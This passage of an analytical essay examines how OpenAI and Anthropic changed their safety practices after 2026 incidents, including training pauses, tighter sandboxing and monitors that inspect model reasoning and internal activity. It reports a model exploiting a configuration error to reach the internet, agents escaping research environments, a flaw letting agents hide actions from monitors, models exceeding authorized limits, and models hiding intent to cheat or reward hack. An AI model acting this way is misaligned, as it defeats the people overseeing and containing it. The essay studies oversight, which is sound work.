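The July incident gave OpenAI direct evidence that its controls on models in training and testing were too weak. By August 18, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models improve by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. OpenAI interrupted its main work within five weeks, which is quick for a company of its size.

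Most of the changes made the existing system stricter. OpenAI isolated its research environments more thoroughly, restricted their network access and removed privileges that staff and services did not need. It extended monitoring to all training and testing in which sufficiently capable models used tools. If a monitor reported a likely breach, the responsible teams were expected to stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

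The new monitors also used more than a model's written reasoning, the notes it writes while working through a problem. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers had reported that a model planning to cheat on a task often said so in its reasoning. They warned that if developers punished a model for this, it might learn to hide its intentions and cheat anyway. They still considered the reasoning one of the few tools people would have for supervising very capable models.

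By August 2026, OpenAI first checked a model with classifiers that inspected its internal activity as it produced each piece of text. Automated investigators then examined the model's actions and whatever reasoning was available. OpenAI was therefore no longer relying on the written reasoning alone. This is consistent with having lost some confidence in the reasoning, but OpenAI could also have added other checks while trusting it as much as before. Showing that OpenAI had changed its mind would require its estimates of how many problems the written reasoning revealed before and after the incident.

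On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run, according to its *Path to Astra*. On September 20, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause.

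During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape that its engineers had not known about. OpenAI fixed these before training resumed and also barred internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), an earlier review by two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified this.

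The second incident could have happened even if the first round of repairs worked. Suppose the repairs halved the chance that any one escape attempt would succeed, while more capable models made twice as many attempts. Incidents would then be as common as before. But if models keep becoming more capable, a company in this position has to make repairs faster and faster to keep incidents from becoming more common.

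OpenAI also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Shelving it was probably more expensive than a pause of a few days, because OpenAI can't earn revenue from a model it hasn't released. The decision also shows that a test result could change OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI did not need to change its beliefs to make it, since a lab with release tests is supposed to hold back a model that fails one.

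Nearly all of this was first-order learning. OpenAI improved its containment and monitoring on the assumption that, if these were good enough, it could safely train more capable models. It expected AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A second-order change would have meant questioning whether better containment could keep up with more capable models, or whether OpenAI's training methods were producing the behavior it had to contain.

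There were some signs that OpenAI might change its assumptions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI was expanding its research on deception, unauthorized actions and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI also planned to revise its Preparedness Framework, its policy for responding to dangerous abilities. It would be changing an assumption if the revised policy made the start of a large training run depend on evidence about how earlier models behaved. OpenAI had briefly applied such a condition to one run in August.

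### Too slow, or too ready to change

The delays suggest that labs respond quickly when something goes visibly wrong. Each delay in the table runs from when the evidence was public, or the lab had it internally, to the first change that required a sacrifice. Other starting dates could be justified, especially for the pause promise.

| Change | Evidence | Delay | Effect on the lab's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
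| OpenAI publishes open weights again | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 6.5 months | Looser |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | RAND's report, May 2024 | 21 months | Looser |
| OpenAI pauses training | July 2026 incident | About 5 weeks | Tighter |
| OpenAI pauses training again | September 20, 2026 incident | Within a day | Tighter |
| Anthropic postpones a training run | July 2026 incident | About 3.5 months, if its prospectus disclosed the delay | Tighter |

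Anthropic's last delay would look shorter if measured to an earlier change. In August, the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

In these five cases, the labs tightened their limits faster than they loosened them, as one would expect of companies that err on the side of caution, which Altman said OpenAI would do. But the difference may have more to do with the evidence than with the labs, because an attack on another company is hard to overlook, while disappointment with governments builds up over years. The tighter limits also tended to be temporary. One of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and Anthropic's postponement was for at least six weeks. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it had not restored the promise when it announced the postponement in November.

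Someone who thinks labs learn too slowly can point out that both companies, though they changed a great deal, continued to believe that they should build the most capable models and manage the danger as they went. Polaroid similarly explored digital photography without giving up its belief in film. The labs' belief may be correct, but these cases offer little evidence that either lab tested it.

The promises made by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic could support the view that labs change too readily. Each company moved away from a position that had attracted supporters, and did so when the position had become expensive or was about to. On this view, their beliefs are not firm enough to rely on, and the research on strong cultures barely applies to these companies.

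The choice of cases favors both conclusions. In a hypothetical example, Birch published 40 beliefs and policies in 2023, and by 2026 the evidence went against ten of them. Birch revised four of those ten. It also dropped four of the other 30 because competition made them inconvenient.

Birch revised 40% of the positions it should have revised and 13% of those it had no new reason to doubt. A journalist who collects its eight reversals will conclude that it changes its mind constantly, while a critic who looks for outdated beliefs will find the six it still holds and conclude that it is stubborn. Both describe the lab accurately, but neither could calculate the two rates without the full list of 40 positions.

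Most cases in this section belong to the journalist's collection, because a policy that never changes produces no announcement or date. The measured delays are therefore biased toward short ones. The table includes a lab that took 21 months to revise a policy but omits labs that still haven't revised a mistaken one. Anthropic also appears more often than its rivals, partly because it made more detailed promises. If a lab never says when it would pause, outsiders can't tell whether it later changed its mind.

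Listing each lab's beliefs in advance would avoid much of this bias. Anthropic has made this easier for its own plans by publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, promising to grade its progress openly and keeping old versions available. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the October 19 version includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, with a deadline. It will be easy to check whether Anthropic meets the deadline, but a roadmap of goals contains few claims about the world that could turn out to be false. Researchers would have to look for those in the essays and founding statements.
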